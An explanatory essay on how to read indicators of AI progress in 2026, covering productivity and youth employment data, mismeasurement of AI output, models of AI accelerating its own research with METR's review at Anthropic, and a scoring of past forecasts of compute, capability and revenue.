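US productivity grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is below the 2.5 percent of the late 1990s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualized rate for that quarter alone. The two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent in the previous three quarters.

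If AI were already raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time, so the faster growth is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

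Most firms don't report an effect from AI. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, about the same share as before, even though more companies were using AI.

In controlled experiments, AI often makes people faster. Soto and colleagues point out that these experiments usually time a single task, such as writing code. If the code then waits a week for approval, the firm gains little.

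### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI has had as little visible effect on total employment as on productivity. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of the businesses that answered said AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest reported increases and decreases in almost equal numbers. Announced layoffs are an erratic indicator. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Layoff counts also miss jobs that firms decide not to fill.

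AI's first effect on the economy may have been to leave some jobs unfilled. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

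Some details point to AI as a cause of the gap, which comes mainly from less hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the US and the UK. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries.

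Fortune (2026) reports that critics blamed the gap on higher interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work. But they also list several weaknesses: the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In a summary of the paper, they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, which provided the headline figures in earlier versions, have become more sensitive to technical choices.

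Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. This doesn't directly contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from an AI-exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

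AI has probably reduced hiring in some entry-level jobs, but it is unlikely to have caused the full 19 percent. The earliest part of the decline is especially hard to attribute to AI because so few businesses used it in 2023. The continued widening in 2025 and 2026 is more consistent with an effect of AI.

### Spending up 2.4-fold, production up 24-fold

The statistics may also be flat because they measure AI badly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute, valued at rental prices, rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or more than 140 percent a year. They also estimate that quality-adjusted AI production grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

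Both figures can be right because the second measures how much AI the money bought. For models at a fixed level of benchmark performance, the price per token fell by 97 percent a year, a factor of 35. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94 percent, a factor of 16. Spending 2.4 times as much at a sixteenth of the price buys about 39 times as much inference. Training and research grew about 9-fold, because physical compute tripled and algorithms became almost three times as efficient. Korinek and McKelvey assume that inference and research each take half of the compute, so they average 39 and 9 to get a 24-fold increase, or growth of about 2,300 percent.

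Korinek and McKelvey define "AI GDP" as the value that AI computation adds to the economy, and estimate it at about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US airlines. At 2023 prices, it would be $31 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. Such figures are easy to misread, because nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) makes the related objection that GDP measures market transactions, which depend on what buyers want as well as on what technology can supply.

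GDP misses some real benefits. Official statisticians rarely estimate quality-adjusted price declines of even 20 to 30 percent a year. If they fully adjusted AI prices for quality and all the improvement reached the products people buy, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement changes the headline figures much today. When a law firm uses AI to draft a contract, the AI is an intermediate good, so GDP counts only the contract. If the contract is no better or cheaper than before, GDP should not rise.

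Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, describe other gaps. In May 2025, only about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid for the standard subscription, and household consumption in the national accounts leaves out what free users received. AI can even reduce measured production while making people better off, as when a patient gets good advice from a chatbot instead of visiting a clinic.

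Coyle criticizes GDP more broadly as at best a lagging indicator of structural change. She and Poquiz observe that statistics on steam engines and cotton would have shown more of both during the Industrial Revolution, but not the rise of the factory system. They recommend collecting data on how people spend their time at work and which tasks they do. No such data is yet collected regularly enough to forecast from.

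Economists who studied the internet found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain slow productivity growth, and the same is probably true of AI so far. Korinek and McKelvey worry more about the future. Competition between models now drives AI prices down almost as fast as quality rises. If AI could replace workers, its price might depend more on wages and fall more slowly. Growth in AI production would then start to raise GDP, possibly suddenly.

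### When use outran capability

ChatGPT is a clear case of an impact indicator rising without much change in capability. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, using a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and programmers had been able to pay for similar models for most of that year. The main changes were extra training for conversation, a simple chat window and free access. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

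The number of people using AI grew enormously in the winter after ChatGPT's release, while benchmark scores improved only slightly. A jump in use can therefore mean that someone has made an existing ability convenient, and a long lag between capability and use can end abruptly. Businesses adopted AI much more slowly than individuals. Ten months after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 4 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

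### Which series move first

Soto and colleagues expect indicators to move in the order that economists associate with earlier general-purpose technologies: capability rises and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and finally productivity and employment change. They describe the American economy in mid-2026 as still in a "buildout phase".

The series have mostly followed that order since ChatGPT's release. User numbers rose within weeks, chip orders rose within months, and AI companies' revenue followed as products improved. Investment was the first to show clearly in national statistics. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP, although imports offset part of its effect on growth. Even in the job market, the largest measured change so far comes from inputs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment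 linked to data centers is 319,000 above trend, compared with 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023.

It took four years for a quarter of American firms to adopt AI. Over the same period, AI may have affected the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, but it has had no clear effect on aggregate productivity. Electricity took much longer than four years to affect productivity, and the lags in other series are not predictable enough to estimate when productivity should respond to AI.

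The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If they are right, productivity statistics may not show a clear effect before 2029. Their forecasts may well be too low, as businesses' forecasts of their own AI adoption were. But if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in those three years, and anyone who waits for the productivity figures will miss that growth.

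## When AI speeds up AI research

Waiting for productivity figures is even riskier if AI helps to build its own successors, because its effects then feed back into its inputs. This feedback happens inside a few companies, so capabilities could start improving faster before anything unusual appeared in data on investment, sales or employment.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. People often confuse this with fully automating AI research. In their model, a machine smarter than people might not set off an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding new improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in the 1960s that such a machine would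 "unquestionably" set one off.

Their baseline model follows algorithmic efficiency, A, and the rate at which researchers improve it, written Ȧ. A higher A affects Ȧ in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, with or without AI. Better algorithms also raise capability, C, and more capable models speed up the search. Progress keeps accelerating if:

(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

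The threshold is one because the growth rate of efficiency is Ȧ divided by A. When A doubles, Ȧ has to more than double for the growth rate to rise.

Suppose the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. Doubling A then multiplies Ȧ by 1.74 (2^0.8), so the growth rate of efficiency falls by 13 percent. If models become more useful for research and the second elasticity rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1. Doubling A then multiplies Ȧ by 2.14, and the growth rate rises by 7 percent. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

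| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| 1.1 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 10.4 months |

If the total stayed at 1.1 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. That can't happen, so the elasticities would have to fall eventually, and the acceleration would be temporary. The two cases differ little at first. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by much more than the gap between 13.8 and 11.2 months, so outsiders probably couldn't tell for several years which case they were in.

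### Fifteen percent or nine?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The elasticity of capability to training compute is 6.5, and it is assumed to be the same for efficiency. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research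 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Claude. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, because a given improvement helps researchers more once models can do real work.

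The 15 percent threshold is less certain than it looks, because different published estimates of efficiency growth give very different thresholds even when everything else stays the same.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

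At the highest estimate, a 9 percent gain would be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, and it would already be doing so. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI became more efficient but couldn't take on new tasks, the tasks left to humans would hold up progress. The laboratory would have to spread a fixed number of chips over more work if AI took on new tasks without becoming more efficient.

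He measures capability and efficiency each with a rate of return, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. For efficiency, the rate is the number of times the supply of automated research labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so 49 percent may be too high.

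### How laboratories measure uplift

Nobody has measured the gain in research per ECI point directly. Most figures come from asking staff, whose estimates can be wrong. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside organization interview employees and managers, ideally in the same way at every company.

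Counts of finished work don't rely on people's impressions, but they are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR tries to infer researcher uplift from the company's code output. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work had sped up too, or that much of the extra code was worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before.

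Other measures test narrower skills. In an Anthropic study of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. These results show which parts of research AI can do, but they can't be combined into one uplift figure. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer randomized trials, run inside laboratories, that compare researchers using models of different capability.

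### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the best outside evidence. METR staff spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

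The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

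METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also reports that METR is confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If METR is right, someone watching only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

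Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress that would narrow the 7 to 42 percent range in the table above. METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety research.

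A company's public account of how much AI speeds up its research can also differ from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

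If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. Compute growth didn't speed up, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has an exponent of 0.5, so doubling the pace takes a 4-fold uplift in labor and tripling it takes a 9-fold uplift. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10-fold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12-fold.

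The match is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.8, which Douglas and Verstyuk assigned to researchers, tripling the pace takes only four times as much labor. With 0.2, which is closer to labor's share of spending at a frontier laboratory, it takes 243 times as much, far more than anyone reports.

The newer self-reports also allow a rough update of the 9 percent figure. Reported uplift tripled, from 4-fold to 12-fold, in about six months. If models improved at the usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, they gained 7 points in that time, and uplift grew 17 percent per point. If they improved twice as fast, they gained 14 points, and uplift grew 8 percent per point. The 15 percent threshold lies between these two estimates, so they don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

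### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could speed up its own development without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow part, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad part, which raises production. AI needs only the narrow part to speed up its own development. Better algorithms would probably improve coding, mathematics and other work that a program can check, but might do little for jobs where AI lacks data. Broad capability could also catch up suddenly, for example if a narrow system discovered how to learn new tasks from very few examples.

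The narrow loop could stall too. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute needed from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold. Progress would speed up and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process.

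Test results so far are consistent with a mainly narrow acceleration. The doubling at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, while models still fell short on METR's tests of judgment. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm. If the acceleration stayed narrow, scores in coding and mathematics would rise faster and faster while productivity stayed flat. From outside, that would look much like the usual delay before firms adopt a new technology.

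### Indicators from inside the laboratory

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) proposes three groups of indicators.

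| Group | Examples | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capability | Long tasks, messy tasks, learning new skills on the fly | May lead | Few good measures besides METR's time horizon |
| AI research benchmarks | Engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, directing research | Leads | No known benchmarks for the last two |
| Activity inside companies | Division of research spending, hiring, size of tasks given to AI, algorithmic progress, gap between internal and public models | Trails | Companies may not share it |

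Companies change their spending and staffing only after models have become useful, so these indicators trail the automation of AI research. They would still be early signs for someone forecasting GDP. A longer gap between building a model and releasing it would be especially informative, since a company that relies on AI for research has a reason to keep its best model to itself.

The research benchmarks cover a series of levels, from engineering up to directing research. Full automation requires the highest levels, but there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before it happens. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how long models take to move from each level to the next.

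Some workshop participants expected AI to automate more and more of AI research, with each gain speeding up the next. Others expected the tasks AI can't do to slow the rest of the work, or researchers to keep finding new work that only people can do. Even good data might not settle this disagreement, because each side can explain away awkward evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could see a basic limit on their intelligence and the other a software problem that someone would soon fix. The workshop's most useful test may be whether human researchers keep taking on new kinds of tasks as AI takes over the old ones.

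### Revenue that buys compute

In a second loop, revenue from today's models pays for the chips that train the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this loop operates within individual companies, where it can speed up AI progress even if GDP hardly changes.

If a company's compute grows in proportion to its revenue, this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself when:

(elasticity of revenue to capability) × (elasticity of capability to compute and data) > 1

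If we use 6.5 for compute and ignore data, each additional ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 15 percent. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. At 14 ECI points a year, the 2025 and early 2026 rates equal revenue growth of about 12 and 16 percent per point.

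This calculation overstates the loop's strength, because revenue also grew as more customers started using abilities that models already had. Revenue growth has since slowed, at least at Anthropic. One company can use higher revenue to outbid others for chips, but the whole industry can't buy chips faster than factories make them.

Revenue can still be an early indicator of compute, because large data centers take a year or two to build. The research loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, can work faster because better algorithms don't require new data centers.

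### Would economic data arrive too late?

People who expect a strong feedback loop in AI research think economic statistics would give little or no warning of it. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Even public capability scores could lag behind actual progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That conclusion is harder to defend when its unreleased models are included.

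Others expect bottlenecks to preserve roughly the old order. New algorithms may work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past ones, and a laboratory with many more AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Chip deliveries would then remain an early sign of progress. Models may also need new data for each kind of work, and in fields where even the best experts rely on trial and error, AI would have to wait for experimental results. These delays would give capability and economic statistics time to reflect the change. Politics could cause further delays. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

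METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The finding is some evidence against an early slowdown in research, but not against a long delay before the wider economy changes. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI now expect human-level systems soon but think these will take a long time to transform the physical world. On that view, economic data could still be useful after AI research is automated.

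The disagreement is partly one of degree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even a 20 percent chance would make it worth collecting figures from inside the laboratories now.

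## How forecasts built on each indicator have fared

It will take years to find out whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right about an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of compute, capability and revenue can be checked much sooner, and by late 2026 there are enough results to compare the three approaches.

### Compute

In 2020, Cotra's biological anchors model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022, she moved her own median to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite newer analyses that put updated trends into such models and get central dates around 2030. Much of this 20-year shift comes from effective compute growing faster than Cotra had assumed. The table compares her assumptions, which apply from 2025 onward, with recent growth rates.

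| Trend | Cotra's assumption, per year | Recent growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold to 3-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |

In orders of magnitude, errors in forecasting company spending account for about half of the shortfall, errors about algorithms for most of the rest, and errors about chips for very little. The comparison is rough because the recent rates are averages that include years before 2025. It also tests only Cotra's estimate of what developers can afford. Nobody knows yet whether any of her anchors is close to the compute that transformative AI requires.

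Older forecasts also used the brain as a guide. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits this method with a surprisingly good record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. The praise seems premature, because only Moravec's 2010 date has passed, and it was wrong. The other dates look good mainly because they match what many forecasters now expect.

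Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection has been more accurate on total growth in effective compute than on the details. He expected effective compute to grow 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027, or about 18-fold a year, and the usual estimate of recent growth is 15-fold a year. But he expected training compute to keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or 18-fold over two and a half years. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Much of the progress came from reasoning, which he had counted separately as "unhobbling". The deadline for his forecast that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 is still a year away.

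### Capability

METR's original trend was too slow. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour, and it had been doubling every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR instead measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, which the original trend would not have reached until December 2027.

A change of tasks may explain part of the difference. METR noted in February 2026 that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Those tasks could not have been used to measure a horizon of 27 hours, so the November figure comes from a newer, harder set. Still, the new tasks would have to inflate the horizon almost fourfold to explain the whole gap.

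A forecast made at the time from the most recent trend would have been more accurate. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the doubling time at seven months until the middle of 2024 and four months since. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a four-month doubling time gives 32 hours by November 2026, fairly close to the result. However, forecasters in March 2025 had only about nine months of data for the faster trend, compared with six years for the slower one.

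### Revenue and productivity

The longer trend predicted Anthropic's revenue more accurately. Three years of tenfold growth pointed to $68 billion a year by the end of October 2026, and the company reported $81 billion. Wiblin described a much steeper trend over the first months of 2026, equivalent to 85-fold growth in a year. From $47 billion in May, that rate would have brought revenue to about $300 billion by October. He presented this trend as a naive extrapolation and warned that it averaged over a very short period.

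Forecasts from recent data were therefore more accurate than those from a longer history for time horizons, but less accurate for revenue. These two cases don't support a general rule about how much history to use when extrapolating a trend.

Other revenue forecasts were too low. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. Extending that trend gives $82 billion a year by the end of 2026. By July of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was already $100 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

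Economists' forecasts of productivity are harder to score, mostly because those for whole economies tend to cover a decade. Economists expected AI to save software developers time in METR's first trial, and it slowed them down, but that was a small experiment. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the ten years after widespread adoption. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in total factor productivity at no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years.

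Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the latest year, but this doesn't show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Goldman's is right. Acemoglu predicts that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is too small to see in the statistics. Goldman's estimate is for the period after AI is widely adopted, which has arguably not begun, since only a quarter of American businesses use it.

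### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Some of them came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events). Several questions ask about the end of 2026, but outcomes had already exceeded the forecasts.

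| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
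| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effects (most forecasters) | No large effects |

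Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

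He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 percent raises a score of 10 percent to about 20, not 12. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will therefore be far too low once scores start to climb.

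The largest errors concerned mathematical research. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

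Experts were no closer to agreement in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent.

### Were the errors larger for capability?

Converting the errors into time makes them easier to compare. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro passed Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 at least a year early, and the 80 percent time horizon passed the typical forecast eight months early. Combined revenue passed the superforecasters' forecast at least five months early. *AI 2027* underestimated the largest company's revenue by a factor of 1.7, an error of about three months at tenfold growth a year.

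On this evidence, forecasters made larger errors about capability, especially in mathematics, than about revenue. The capability errors were all in the same direction. Revenue errors were more mixed, since Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and suspects that was too high.

Forecasters were most accurate about GDP and employment, but they deserve little credit for this, because someone who knew nothing about AI would have been equally accurate by assuming that the economy would carry on as usual. That assumption would fail badly if AI transformed the economy.

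Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI could do, but they have sometimes overestimated how much a given ability would change the economy. Adamczewski, for example, would have made the second error with GPQA scores. The two errors can partly cancel in a forecast of economic effects.

### How one forecast changed its indicators

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its dates and explained why, so its record shows how much the choice of indicator matters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. The pseudonymous critic titotal then found errors in the model behind the scenario. The project accepted in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that correcting the main error would have delayed the median date for a superhuman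 coder by about nine months.

The project published a new model in December 2025. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster extends METR's trend and guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model converts that horizon into the effective compute required and simulates when a developer will reach it, allowing for slower growth in chips and for AI speeding up research.

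The AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. It attributed most of the change to a better model of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. The timing was unlucky, because programmers were just discovering that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete large projects by itself.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the dates forward again in April. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, a choice no measurement could have settled. At four months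 per doubling, that cut alone accounts for about six months, or roughly a third, of the change in his date.

### Adding uplift and revenue

This problem was one reason the project added two more indicators in August 2026. Nobody knows what time horizon full automation of coding requires, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The December model assumes it is, and when one reader removed that assumption, the model's forecast for the Automated Coder moved later, to 2042.

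Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, has a clearer target. A company that would rather keep its AI than its engineers must be getting an enormous speedup from it. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

months until target = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

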